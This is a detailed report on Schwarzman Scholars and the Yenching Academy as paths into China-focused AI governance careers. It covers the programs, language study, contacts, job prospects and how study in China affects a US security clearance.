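# Schwarzman Scholars and graduate study in China as a route into China-focused AI governance

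## What is this route, and who recommends it?

Schwarzman Scholars is a one-year master's program in global affairs at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Yenching Academy is a master's program in China studies at Peking University, also in Beijing. Both teach in English, take most of their students from outside China and pay nearly all of a student's costs. Some career advisers suggest them to people who want to work on China-focused AI governance. That work is research, advice, diplomacy or translation on how China develops and regulates AI and how it deals with other countries over AI risk. The idea is to spend a year in Beijing, learn about the country and its institutions, and then take a job where few colleagues have that knowledge.

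Much of this advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career guidance for people who want to work on large global problems, especially AI risk.

### The jobs it leads to

*China-related AI safety and governance*, an 80,000 Hours career review updated as recently as 2026, has the fullest list of jobs. For an American, the most obvious job is think tank analyst. Analysts follow Chinese AI companies and regulators, write reports and brief officials. Employers include the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their analysts may also join track-two dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often with former officials present.

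AI companies in the US and UK also employ policy staff, and someone with a China background could advise colleagues on how Chinese readers will take an announcement, or start joint safety work with a Chinese laboratory. 80,000 Hours thinks that companies rarely advertise such posts and that a candidate may have to create one. Another option is translating Chinese AI documents into English, as CSET and Stanford University's DigiChina project do, but full-time translation work is hard to find. Jobs inside China include safety research at companies and universities, and policy research at institutes with ties to ministries. Few Americans will work at those institutes, because they favor graduates of top Chinese universities and Chinese citizenship matters most in the roles closest to the government.

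Some of these jobs require a security clearance, a government's decision that a person may see classified information. Many US government jobs in national security do, but 80,000 Hours expects that only a small fraction of roles at the think tanks it names do. Policy advisers at AI companies and translators can usually work without one. The effect of a year in Beijing on getting a clearance therefore matters more to a future intelligence analyst than to a future translator.

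80,000 Hours lists China and technology policy work inside the US, UK and EU governments among the routes it has not investigated, so its advice has a gap for Americans who want a government career.

### The two programs

| | Schwarzman Scholars | Yenching Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Master of Global Affairs, Tsinghua University | Master's in China Studies, Peking University |
| Length | One year | Two years, the second often spent outside Beijing |
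| Language of teaching | English | English |
| Chinese needed for entry | None | None, but an advantage |
| Class entering in 2026 | 150 | 124 |
| Nationalities | Targets: 40% US, 20% China, 40% elsewhere | About 75% international |
| Age | 18 to 28 | No strict limit; average 23 |
| Share of applicants admitted | About 2.6% | Below 3% |
| Who pays | Private endowment | University endowment, private donors and Chinese public bodies |

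Schwarzman Scholars has become harder to get into. The first class, which arrived in 2016, had 111 students from about 3,050 applicants, or 3.6%. For the class of 2026–27, Schwarzman Scholars (2026) chose 150 people from just over 5,800 applicants, or about 2.6%. This was the most applications it has ever had. Nearly 400 candidates reached an interview, and more than a third of them were chosen.

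Yenching's acceptance rate is less certain. Georgetown University in Qatar's *Brian Wibowo Named 2025 Yenching Scholar at Peking University* puts it below 3% for a class of 114, but doesn't give the exact number of applicants. The newest class has 96 international and 28 Chinese students (Yenching Academy, 2026).

Schwarzman Scholars judges candidates on leadership, intellect and character. Its interviewers include chief executives, university presidents and, according to the brochure of Schwarzman Scholars (2026), former heads of state. Yenching also values leadership but asks for more academic evidence: a research statement of up to 1,500 words and letters from two professors in the applicant's intended field. Yenching Academy's *Information for Partner University Internal Nomination Process* (2026) gives the rules for the September 2027 intake, for which general applications closed on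 November 30, 2026. Students and alumni of partner universities must apply through their own university. Yenching also warns applicants of Chinese descent to check their citizenship status early, because Peking University cancels an international student's admission if the authorities find that the student is still a Chinese citizen.

Schwarzman students take much of a common core together in the fall. An older Schwarzman Scholars brochure lists courses in Chinese culture and history, the global economy, leadership, comparative government and international relations. The list does not include AI policy, although the dean of Schwarzman College, Xue Lan, is a prominent figure in Chinese AI governance. All students must take Mandarin classes in the fall, whatever their level, according to *Schwarzman Scholarship*, Georgetown University's guide for its applicants. Students also spend a week on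 a field course in another region of China, and the program arranges mentors and internships.

Yenching students design more of their own programme. They write a thesis in one of six areas, including politics and international relations, law and society, and economics and management. They can also take China-related courses taught in Chinese elsewhere in the university for credit if they have recently passed HSK 6, an advanced level of China's official Chinese-language test, with high enough marks. Applicants who already have good Chinese can therefore get much more out of Yenching.

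The Yenching degree takes two years, but many students spend only the first in Beijing. Every student receives a first-year fellowship that covers tuition, housing, a return journey, basic medical insurance, a monthly stipend and research expenses. Students in good standing who want to stay in Beijing can apply for a second year of support, and about half of a class stays, according to Georgetown University's *Yenching Scholarship*. One of the grants, the Zhuoyue Scholarship, is meant for people with more work experience. It pays the full sum in one year in Beijing, after which the student must finish and defend the thesis outside mainland China.

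The two programs differ more sharply in who funds them. The American investor Stephen A. Schwarzman founded Schwarzman Scholars in 2013, and a private endowment covers its costs. Yenching draws on its own endowment and on other donors, including Peking University's foundation, the Bai Xian Asia Institute and the International Confucian Association. It also receives money from the China Scholarship Council, which acts for the Ministry of Education, and the Beijing Municipal Education Commission, whose scholarship is for students "who understand and have goodwill toward China." Yenching strongly encourages admitted students to apply for these outside grants. An American who may later seek a security clearance would want to know the source of the money before accepting it.

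### What 80,000 Hours has advised

80,000 Hours first made a full case for this path in its 2018 guide *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, which it has since edited. It argued that China mattered to almost every problem on its list, especially AI, and that few people in effective altruism knew the country. (Effective altruism is a movement, which 80,000 Hours helped start, that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of doing good.) Organizations that wanted effective altruists who knew China could not find them. 80,000 Hours guessed that the movement needed at least ten people with good knowledge of the field, meaning three or more years of study or of life in China, and that at least thirty should try the path to reach that number.

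80,000 Hours included both scholarships among its proposed first steps because they offer a year at a top university and an introduction to influential people, but it warned that they were extremely competitive. The list of first steps came from several weeks of research by a specialist it had commissioned, who had himself studied at Tsinghua. 80,000 Hours called the work "very preliminary." A graduate of Schwarzman College would have completed one year of its three-year standard.

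The later career review on AI is cooler. The 2018 guide has the rating "recommended" and rests on what 80,000 Hours calls a medium-depth investigation. The AI review has the rating "sometimes recommended" and rests on a shallow one. It would be too quick to call this a downgrade, since the guide covers every kind of global catastrophe and the review covers AI alone, and both ratings are still in place. But the argument has become more guarded. In the review, 80,000 Hours sets out four things that must all be true for a person to have much effect:

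- they are in a position to influence the important decisions when those decisions fall due;
- they have the judgment and knowledge to push in a good direction;
- AI turns out to have very large benefits or harms;
- the problem of coordination between countries can be solved, but would not be solved without extra effort.

It thinks all four together somewhat unlikely, and expects that the median person on this path will have little impact. It still recommends the path to people who fit it well, because the effect could be very large if the conditions do hold and because knowledge of China is useful in other careers. The scholarships have shrunk to a single line near the end, among the suggestions for people who want to build general knowledge and career capital first. (Career capital is the stock of skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that makes later jobs attainable.)

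80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* also suggests Schwarzman Scholars, along with a dual degree that Tsinghua runs with the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. However, it advises people to aim for the highest-ranked university that will take them, in the West or in China, because an impressive credential is probably worth more than time in China, which they can get in many other ways. It adds that people interested in future technology might study machine learning first and turn to China later.

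An applicant can go to Beijing and still follow the advice about rank, because Tsinghua and Peking University are the leading universities in mainland China, and a fellowship that rejects about 97 of every 100 applicants is a credential in itself. The recommendations can conflict for someone with offers from both Schwarzman Scholars and a leading US policy school. The advice about rank may well favor the American school. In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours argued that people generally gain real familiarity with a culture by living in it, which favors Beijing.

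The choice between them depends on whether the "many other ways" of living in China are really open, and fewer are open to Americans than before. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a working group of the nonprofit US-China Education Trust, found that several US government programs that used to pay for study in China are still suspended or closed for use there, including the Fulbright and Boren fellowships and the Critical Language Scholarship. In its AI review, 80,000 Hours still cites Boren's preference for China as a sign that time in the country need not hurt a government career, but that evidence now looks out of date. An American can still pay for a language course, teach English or find a job in a Chinese city. None of those provides much of a credential, though, while a funded master's degree provides both a credential and time in China. The case for the two scholarships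 is therefore somewhat stronger than the advice about rank suggests, at least for people who are sure that they want the year in China.

In all three pieces 80,000 Hours warns that a background in China could shut a person out of some Western government jobs.

### A view from inside the field

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, wrote its 2022 guide for beginners, *China Policy*. His view is not wholly independent of 80,000 Hours, since he accepts its argument that China analysts have an unusually important role, but his practical advice comes from his own work and is blunter. He tells readers to get very good at Chinese early, because the time for it runs out. He thinks the best way to do so is to live in China, and he finds it hard to see how anyone gets to know the country without a long stay.

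He does not think this route is the surest way into a job. For a policy job in Washington, he calls it the "dominant strategy" to live there, take a master's degree at a local school and do internships during term. Even that guarantees nothing, he says, and it does little to improve a person's Chinese or make their analysis more original. An applicant therefore has to choose between being near employers and knowing the subject. His first test for whether to take a master's at all is whether the applicant has a scholarship or plenty of spare money, and a place at either Beijing program meets that test.

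Schneider also tells readers to discount career advice heavily, including his own, because almost everyone recommends roughly what they did themselves. The same caution applies to a former Tsinghua student's list of first steps.

### How many Americans go

80,000 Hours states in its guidance on emerging powers that roughly 20% of all US students in China are Schwarzman Scholars, but it gives no source or date for the figure. If the figure were current, anyone considering this route would have to treat the program as the main way for US students to study in China.

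According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Schwarzman Scholars aims to draw 40% of each class from the United States, or 60 people in a class of 150. USCET estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, compared with 11,000 in 2019.

- Now: 60 ÷ 2,000 = 3%
- With the 2019 total: 60 ÷ 11,000 = about 0.5%
- Total at which 60 students would make 20%: 60 ÷ 0.20 = 300

USCET's estimate is an upper limit, so the present share is at least 3%. A share of 20% would need a total of only about 300 American students in all of China, which could be true of the pandemic years when the borders were closed, but of hardly any others. Schneider's guide supports this. In 2022, with China's zero-COVID policy still in force, he named Schwarzman Scholars as the lucky few whose program had the connections to get them into the country. The 20% figure most likely dates from about then. It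 might also be true of graduate students alone, whom USCET does not count separately, but 80,000 Hours did not limit the figure to them.

The 60 American Schwarzman Scholars are 3% of the Americans in USCET's estimate, but most of those Americans are undergraduates on short programs. Fewer than 1,000 are not, and the scholars are at least 6% of that group. Yenching aims to draw 25 to 30% of its international students from the US and Canada combined, which would be 24 to 29 people in the newest class. Together, the two programs take fewer than 90 Americans a year.

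## What does a year in Beijing give someone who wants to work on AI policy?

People who recommend the two programs expect graduates to come home with better Chinese, contacts in Chinese institutions and a credential that employers respect. Class hours are mostly enough to judge the language benefit. Most of the evidence on contacts and careers comes from the programs and their graduates, who have reasons to describe the results favorably.

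### Chinese

The Foreign Service Institute (FSI), which trains American diplomats, puts Mandarin in its hardest group of languages. Its students need an average of 88 weeks, or 2,200 class hours, to reach "Professional Working Proficiency," which is level 3 in speaking and reading on the US government's 0-to-5 scale. The average Mandarin course at the Defense Language Institute, a military school, takes a similar 2,240 hours over 64 weeks, according to Goodfellow Air Force Base's *Student becomes the teacher* (2022). 80,000 Hours estimates about 18 months of full-time study, and adds that learning to write characters can take much longer and may not be worth it.

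Schwarzman Scholars teaches far less Chinese. Language classes make up two of the 28 credits in Schwarzman College's *Degree Requirements for Master of Global Affairs* (2024), and students can drop them after the fall. Saad Siddiqui had just finished the program and Kevin Wei was about to start it when they wrote *A Review of the Schwarzman Scholars Program for EAs* (2022), a guide for effective altruists. They report two one-hour language classes a week. The program may once have taught more, since a 2018 graduate had a compulsory class four times a week, according to Study International's *Graduate Stories*.

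Yenching requires its international students to study Chinese, but *What are the program requirements?* doesn't list weekly hours, so the calculation below assumes four hours a week. It also assumes 32 teaching weeks a year for both programs, the calendar used in Peking University's *General Information on PKU Chinese Language Training Courses*, which describes full-time language study of 18 to 20 class hours a week.

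The "intermediate" student in the table has covered half of FSI's course and has 1,100 hours to go. FSI divides the course at the same point, with 44 weeks at home and 44 at a school abroad, according to *Teaching the Foreign Service to Speak Foreign Languages* (2016) from ADST, an association that records the history of US diplomacy. A new graduate in Chinese may not be that far along. The average language major at an American university tests at only 1+ or 2, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *American Diplomacy and the Foreign Language Challenge*, and most languages are easier than Chinese.

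| One year of classes | Hours | Share of a beginner's 2,200 | Share of an intermediate's 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman, fall only (2 × 16) | 32 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Schwarzman, all year (2 × 32) | 64 | 3% | 6% |
| Four hours a week (Schwarzman in 2018; assumed for Yenching) | 128 | 6% | 12% |
| Full-time language study at Peking University | 576–640 | 26–29% | 52–58% |

At two hours a week, a beginner would need 34 years to complete FSI's course. The assumption about Yenching matters little, because Yenching would have to teach about seven hours a week to cover even a tenth of the course in a year.

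Some students learn a lot of Chinese outside class by living in Beijing. Siddiqui knew a student who arrived with no Chinese and was between levels 4 and 5 of the six-level HSK a year later, which took far more than the scheduled classes. Some of Siddiqui's friends sat in on a second class one level up, paid for lessons elsewhere and practiced with the Chinese teachers who come to lunch most days. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a Yenching scholar from 2017 to 2019, wrote in a comment on the same review that a beginner who does only what Yenching requires will "maaaybe" pass HSK 3. Neither program teaches a beginner enough Chinese to interview a Chinese official, and Siddiqui and Wei advise people who mainly want to learn the language to go elsewhere.

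Schneider warns in ChinaTalk that even real fluency in Chinese does not guarantee a job, because employers want people who can research and write.

Machine translation has weakened part of the case for learning to read Chinese. In 2022 Schneider saw a lot of untapped value in publishing summaries or annotated translations of Chinese sources, and he suggested this to newcomers as a way to get noticed. An analyst who knows no Chinese can now get a readable English version of a draft regulation in seconds, so a plain translation no longer makes anyone stand out. Annotations still might, because the annotator has to know which of a hundred documents matters, which ministry's opinion counts, and whether a key term means "should" or "must" in the original. Software also does little to help with private conversations over dinner, where people may say things they would not put in writing.

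All this makes speaking Chinese more useful relative to reading it, which slightly favors Schwarzman's Chinese classes. Siddiqui found that they spent a fair amount of time on speaking. Schneider complained that Yenching's classes put too much weight on reading, and he had to persuade his teachers to excuse him from handwriting.

### Contacts

Both universities have links to Chinese AI policy, and Tsinghua's are through Schwarzman College itself. In 2022, according to Siddiqui and Wei, the college's dean, Xue Lan, headed Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, a think tank. He also chaired the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology.

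Tsinghua also has close ties to industry. The AI company Z.ai grew out of the university, and the honorary dean of its AI institute backs RealAI, another AI company. At Peking University, the Alignment and Interaction Research Lab publishes work on the safety of frontier systems. 80,000 Hours lists Z.ai, RealAI and the Peking University lab among the places in China that do work relevant to AI safety.

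It is harder to say how much of this reaches students. The program's tenth-anniversary account mentions electives on AI ethics and, for 2025–26, on cybersecurity and global affairs (Schwarzman Scholars). According to Schwarzman Scholars' *Curriculum*, students can also take courses in Tsinghua's other English-language master's programs, including law, public policy and international relations. On some of the week-long field trips, students shadow a local official, and past hosts have included science and technology bureaus. Each student also chooses a mentor from business, universities, government or nonprofits, usually someone based in Beijing.

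Students have to arrange research placements themselves. The program lists companies, state-owned enterprises, international organizations, nonprofits and schools as internship hosts, but not Xue's institute. Students do have time to approach it, though. Siddiqui and Wei say that some students intern three days a week alongside classes, and that most of the last module, in May and June, is free for internships.

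Yenching offers less on AI. Yenching Academy's *Fact Sheet for Inbound Exchange Students* (2024) lists 40 electives for 2025–26, from Chinese Buddhism to international trade, and none is about AI or technology policy. Yenching Academy's *2-Year Master's Degree Program in China Studies* lists 164 thesis advisers from 26 schools and departments, including law, government and international studies but not computer science. A student could still write a thesis on AI regulation with a law professor, or sit in on courses elsewhere in the university. Schneider wrote his thesis on technology regulation.

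The best testimony about contacts comes from Jason Zhou, an American in Schwarzman's 2021–22 class, whom Siddiqui and Wei quote at length. He found Tsinghua's scholars generally willing to exchange ideas with students and to introduce him to others in Beijing. He thought the year had helped his policy network in China "greatly" and his research skills only "somewhat." But Zhou arrived speaking mostly fluent Mandarin, which Siddiqui and Wei give as part of the reason he got so far. A beginner in the language can't expect to make contacts as easily, so people who already speak Chinese get the most from the year.

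Even Zhou barely got to know any Tsinghua students outside the program. Schwarzman students live, study and mostly eat in their own building, and Siddiqui concedes that people see it as a bubble. Their Chinese classmates are often cosmopolitan. By Schneider's count, only five of the 24 Chinese nationals in Schwarzman's class of 2021 had taken their first degree on the mainland, whereas every mainland student in his own year at Yenching had. Yenching students also eat in the university's canteens and have time to join its clubs.

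Where classmates studied matters for AI policy because Chinese institutes with ties to ministries prefer graduates of top Chinese universities. A Yenching classmate from Peking University or Renmin seems more likely to end up in one than a Schwarzman classmate who went to college in Boston. Yenching is therefore probably better for meeting people who may be senior in twenty years, though Schwarzman probably gives better access to people who are senior now.

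An American may find the foreign professors at Schwarzman just as useful. Susan Shirk, a leading American analyst of China, has taught a course there on Chinese political institutions with Meng Tianguang of Tsinghua, according to Schwarzman Scholars' *A Curriculum for the 21st Century*. In 2022 the economist Barry Naughton led the compulsory course on China. A recommendation from either could carry more weight in Washington than one from a Beijing professor.

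Both programs offer opportunities, but students have to pursue them. One anonymous graduate told Siddiqui and Wei that relationships do not come "on a silver platter," and that even getting an introduction can take a lot of effort. Siddiqui and Wei estimate that fewer than 5% of a class, or at most seven people in a class of 150, work seriously on skills for researching China.

### Careers

Some graduates do work on AI governance. Samuel Curtis arrived at Schwarzman in 2019 more interested in biotechnology than AI, but conversations in the dining hall turned him toward AI, and he took a course on science and technology policy. At a program event he met the adviser who supervised his final project, on AI in China. He then joined The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Schwarzman Scholars' *Scholar Industry Showcase* (2022) tells his story. The program had good reason to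 pick a flattering one, but it is better evidence than a job title because it shows how the year changed his direction. Schneider is the clearest example from Yenching. He built ChinaTalk into a well-known outlet on Chinese technology, though he has been unenthusiastic about what he learned in class.

The wider list covers institutions with very different views of China, but few of the jobs on it involve AI policy. The anniversary account from Schwarzman Scholars includes:

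- Taylah Bland, who works on climate at the Asia Society Policy Institute's China Climate Hub;
- Mallie Prytherch, who worked at the Brookings Institution's China Center and now studies Chinese politics at the University of Hong Kong;
- Elsa Alvarado, whom President Biden appointed to a communications post at the Pentagon in 2021, a year after her class finished;
- Amos Wittenberg, who set up the climate team at Palantir, a data company that works closely with the US military.

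A list like this cannot show that the degree led to the careers on it. The program can choose people who already have a record of leadership, and many of them would have done well anyway. The Daily Trojan's *Alum selected as Schwarzman Scholar* reports that Giancarlo Ceja, a scholar in the 2026–27 class, had worked at the White House and on the staff of a House committee before he went. If he returns to a senior job in Congress, the program can list him, but he was already on that path. The lists also leave out graduates who wanted a policy job and did not find one.

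A better test of the degree's value would follow the finalists who just missed a place. Schwarzman turned down about 250 of the people it interviewed for its newest class. If they did as well over ten years as the scholars it chose, the degree would have added little.

In 2022, Schwarzman Scholars itself paid for year-long fellowships at the Wilson Center, Chatham House, the Asia Society Policy Institute and the National Committee on US-China Relations, and only current students could apply. Some fellows worked on AI standards. These fellowships give graduates a year of published policy work under a think tank's name, which the master's does not. Applicants can ask the program which ones it still funds.

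The other career services steer students away from policy. Schneider rated Schwarzman's as equal to those of top Western graduate schools, but they were strongest in recruiting for banks and consultancies. Yenching's were "bare-bones." According to Siddiqui and Wei's comparison, Schwarzman sends a smaller share of its graduates into government and nonprofits than policy schools do, but a larger share than business schools do.

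### How many jobs there are

The field was tiny when last estimated. 80,000 Hours guessed that, as of 2021, fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full time on AI governance, and that less than a tenth of them, or fewer than 100, worked on coordination between China and the West. In 2022, Schneider estimated that US think tanks and research firms had "maybe only thirty" analysts of Chinese technology. Both figures are guesses by people who know the field, and Schneider's excludes government analysts.

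The two Beijing programs together take nearly 90 Americans a year, about three times Schneider's figure for the whole field. If those thirty posts have since become ninety and one in ten falls vacant each year, there would be nine openings a year for everyone in the country who wants one, including people with doctorates or ten years in government. Most Schwarzman and Yenching students want to do something else, which reduces the competition, but someone who goes to Beijing only to get one of these jobs still has poor odds.

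Schneider warned in ChinaTalk's guide that even proven experts on Chinese technology outnumbered the jobs for them, and that a graduate might have to intern for $15 to $20 an hour before finding a full-time post. He advised people to pair China with a second skill, such as data science or energy policy, because "China generalists are a dying breed." A global affairs degree from Tsinghua is a generalist's degree, but someone who studied computer science before going to Beijing would have a much rarer combination of skills.

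Demand has probably grown since then, though the evidence is indirect. 80,000 Hours points to several events in China. Leading institutions founded the China AI Development and Safety Association in 2024. In 2025, the government acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI in its second AI governance framework, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Shanghai to discuss misaligned systems, and Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body to coordinate AI rules. These events give foreign governments and think tanks more documents to read and more people to meet.

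Relations between Washington and Beijing affect what kind of expert employers want more than how many they want. When the two governments talk about AI, they and the nonprofits around them need people who can run a meeting and explain to each side what the other meant. When talks stall, more of the discussion may have to move to track-two dialogues, and Washington wants more analysts of chips, export controls and military uses. The analyst jobs are more likely to require a security clearance, which a year in Beijing can complicate. An applicant who starts in Beijing in 2027 will be looking for work in 2028 or later and cannot know which kind of expert will be in demand then. Good Chinese and knowledge of a technical subject would be useful in either case.

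### Other ways to get the same things

| Route | Chinese | Contacts | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman Scholars | Very little from classes | Senior figures and an international class | Famous name; think tank fellowships |
| Yenching Academy | Little for beginners; more for advanced students | Chinese classmates and a wider campus | More academic; weak career services |
| Washington master's with internships | Little | US employers | The surest way into a Washington think tank |
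| Johns Hopkins–Tsinghua dual degree | Depends on the student | Both capitals | Highly ranked policy degree plus time in China |
| Full-time language study in Beijing or Taiwan | By far the most | Few in policy | Little credential |
| Journalism in China | Needs good Chinese first | Broad | Published work under one's own name |

For someone whose only goal is a job at a Washington think tank, a master's in Washington is the better choice because employers can try out students as interns.

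In theory, a dual degree looks like the best compromise. Siddiqui and Wei, who had not taken one, thought that dual degrees probably gave students a discipline as well as a background in China, and that China studies programs taught research methods more rigorously than Schwarzman did. They also mention the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, but most people can't enter it at the start because it requires HSK 6.

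People who need Chinese can learn it in Taiwan. FSI sends its students there for the second year of their Chinese course, as Cornelius Kubler notes in his account of its teaching, and in 2022 Schneider found plenty of scholarships for study on the island. But students in Taiwan get no direct experience of the PRC's institutions, which is the main reason to go to Beijing.

Journalism gives a newcomer the widest range of sources. 80,000 Hours suggests international news agencies, which often hire younger reporters for their China bureaus, or English-language outlets such as the *South China Morning Post*, Caixin and Sixth Tone. It advises against Chinese state media, where most of the work is polishing translations. New graduates can expect to intern for about six months first.

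Students can also combine these routes. A year of language study before Schwarzman would fix the program's greatest weakness and make its contacts easier to use. Language study can also come afterward, because graduates can apply to return as "Senior Scholars," who help look after the new class in exchange for a room, meals and a stipend. Some have used that year for intensive Chinese.

### What Chinese citizens get

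Chinese students take advanced English instead of Mandarin. Those from the mainland also take extra political courses, which added three credits at Schwarzman in 2024–25 and include a political theory course at Yenching. Both programs let Chinese students earn a degree taught in English and make international friends without studying abroad. That can matter for a public career, because 80,000 Hours warns that more than six months of study abroad may disqualify people from some Chinese government jobs, such as police posts.

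But the two names may impress foreigners more than Chinese employers. Schneider thought Yenching had little reputation inside China. For those who would rather study in the West, 80,000 Hours suggests the Rhodes Scholarship, which takes about four people a year from the mainland, and the China Oxford Scholarship, which has up to 20 places.

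## How does study in China affect a US security clearance?

Study in China does not by itself disqualify an American from a security clearance, but it gives investigators more to check, which can add months or years to the wait. The greater risk is lasting ties to people, such as a Chinese spouse, relatives in China, or friends and colleagues there the applicant keeps in touch with.

### From job offer to hearing

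Americans can apply for a clearance only after a government agency or a contractor offers them a job that needs one, so a student cannot get a decision before leaving for Beijing.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, normally Standard Form 86 (SF-86). The White House budget office approved a replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). The government collected only about 300 copies of the new form between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform, wants everyone to use the new form by September 2027, so a student who comes home in 2028 may fill it in instead of the SF-86.

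On the SF-86, applicants list foreigners with whom they have had close or continuing contact in the past seven years. Classmates do not necessarily count unless they become personal friends, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. That helps Schwarzman Scholars, because an American in a class of 150 has about 90 foreign classmates. Applicants also list foreign bank accounts, property and business interests, and conferences they attended abroad.

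Investigators check the answers and usually interview the applicant, and adjudicators then decide whether to grant the clearance. If they cannot approve a contractor's employee, they send the employee a statement of reasons listing their concerns. The employee can answer it and ask for a hearing before a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). Either side can appeal the judge's decision. In December 2025, according to a DOHA appeal file, a judge cleared a man despite concerns about his Chinese wife and her family, and the government appealed.

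In April–June 2026, investigations for high-risk positions, which include top secret work, took an average of 82 days. The whole process for these positions took nearly five months, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases, against a target of 75 days. Open background investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 that quarter, so waits may get longer.

Contacts still matter after a person has a clearance. In May 2026, DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs most background investigations, replaced periodic reinvestigations of contractors with continuous vetting (DCSA 2026). Contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

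### What Guideline B covers

Adjudicators in every executive agency use the same thirteen guidelines, set out in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Directive 4, 2017). Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers foreign contacts and interests that could divide a person's allegiance or leave them open to pressure or persuasion. Adjudicators also consider which country is involved and whether it targets Americans for sensitive information, so anyone with ties to China is at a disadvantage.

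A former student is most likely to run into these grounds for concern:

- contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague that creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure;
- connections to a foreign person, group or government that create a conflict of interest;
- shared living quarters that create a heightened risk, whatever the roommate's citizenship;
- failure to disclose a foreign association when required;
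- conduct abroad that could expose the person to blackmail.

Study abroad and foreign degrees are not on the list. They affect a clearance only through any friendships, obligations or conduct that came with them.

An applicant can mitigate a concern by showing that a conflict of loyalties is unlikely, that their ties to the United States are much deeper, or that the foreign contact is casual and infrequent. It also helps if they promptly reported contacts under their agency's rules, or if the contact was on US government business. Adjudicators consider these factors in assessing the whole person, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

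### How judges have applied it

The most encouraging decision for a former student is Harvey (2016), in *ISCR Case No. 12-04461*, a DOHA contractor case. The applicant was a 38-year-old, US-born policy analyst at a defense contractor. He had lived in China from 2003 to 2010, where he taught English and earned a master's degree. He had known a People's Liberation Army officer at his university, had once talked to someone from the Foreign Ministry at a dinner, and had accepted $8,700 in Chinese government scholarships.

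Judge Mark Harvey found that the scholarships raised no concern, because they were open to any foreign student and created no obligation to China. The friendships did raise a concern, and Harvey said that China's record of espionage put a heavy burden of proof on the applicant. The applicant met that burden because he had disclosed his contacts, had no relatives in China, had not been back, and had communicated with nobody living there since 2010. His parents, wife, savings and career were also all in the United States. Harvey did not count the applicant's friendships with Chinese citizens living in America against him, because they were not close enough to be a risk.

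The applicant was also not of Chinese descent, which affected the hearing. The government wanted Harvey to consider material about how Chinese intelligence approaches people who are of Chinese descent or have relatives in China, but Harvey excluded it as irrelevant to him. A Chinese American with the same degree and friends might have had to respond to that material.

The denials involve family. In *ISCR Case No. 20-01188* (Matchinski, 2022), the applicant was a US-born engineer who spoke no Mandarin and had never studied in China. He had met his Chinese wife when both attended an American university. She called her parents every week or two. One of her sisters in China had worked as a radar engineer at a missile institute, and another wrote software for the Chinese government. The engineer had not spoken to his parents-in-law since 2019, but Judge Matchinski still found that he had not fully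 mitigated the risk. A student who gets engaged to a Chinese classmate in Beijing may therefore face a harder case than one who only earns a degree there.

In *ISCR Case No. 11-05102* (Duffy 2012), contact with a former colleague counted against the applicant, a Chinese-born engineer who had lectured at a Chinese university in 2007 at the colleague's invitation. They had once been in touch three to seven times a year, but only once in the year before the hearing. Judge James Duffy mentioned this contact in his reasons for denial, but his final explanation relied on the applicant's ties to his parents, brother and sister in China. The case therefore does not show that emailing a professor once a year would be enough for a denial.

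Two decisions from 2026 suggest that the pattern has lasted, although neither applicant was an American who had studied in China. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093* (Harvey, 2026), the judge who had cleared the policy analyst denied a clearance to a Chinese-born engineer who had excellent reviews but was in touch with his parents in China once or twice a week. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (Hale, 2026), a Spanish-born professor at a leading American university won his case. He had started companies with two Chinese former doctoral students, but one had left their company and the other had reduced the professor's role in theirs. Professional ties to Chinese citizens can therefore be acceptable, at least when they are open and diminishing.

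### Keeping contacts in China

The policy analyst won his case partly because he had cut ties with everyone he knew in China. A Schwarzman or Yenching graduate who did the same would keep the degree, the language skills and the knowledge of how Chinese institutions work, but would lose the contacts, which are one of the main reasons to go.

Staying in touch with professional friends in China carries a risk that is hard to measure. Under an earlier appeal decision that Harvey cited, contact once a month counts as "frequent." A graduate who exchanges monthly messages with three Tsinghua researchers could not easily call that contact casual, and would instead have to argue that ties to the United States outweigh it. None of these decisions settles how a judge would treat an American with no family in China and a few professional friends there.

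The contacts most useful for AI policy are also likely to cause the most concern. An adviser to a ministry knows more about the next regulation than a classmate who went into banking, but as Duffy explained, the risk of coercion is greater when a contact is associated with or depends on an authoritarian government. A think tank analyst who meets such people at a track-two dialogue usually cannot point out, as a diplomat on duty can, that the contact was on US government business.

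### Why 61% is not a student's risk

Bloomberg Businessweek's *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans* analyzed more than 26,000 DOHA decisions on contractors from 1996 to October 2019 and found 2,965 that concerned foreign influence or foreign preference.

| Applicants' foreign ties | Denied, 2000–2009 | Denied, 2010–October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 61% |
| All other countries | 44% | 34% |
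| Iran | 64% | 48% |
| Russia | 52% | 45% |

Judges became stricter about ties to China while becoming more lenient about ties to almost everywhere else. But DOHA judges see only people whom adjudicators have already declined to approve, so the figures leave out everyone who got a clearance without a hearing. Bloomberg Businessweek therefore went too far in concluding that more than three-fifths of contractor applicants with ties to China are rejected.

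Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people with ties to China apply, adjudicators approve 900, and DOHA judges deny 61 of the other 100. The denial rate is then 61% at DOHA but 6.1% for the whole group. The true number approved without a hearing could be higher or lower, and the Performance Accountability Council reports processing times but not denial rates.

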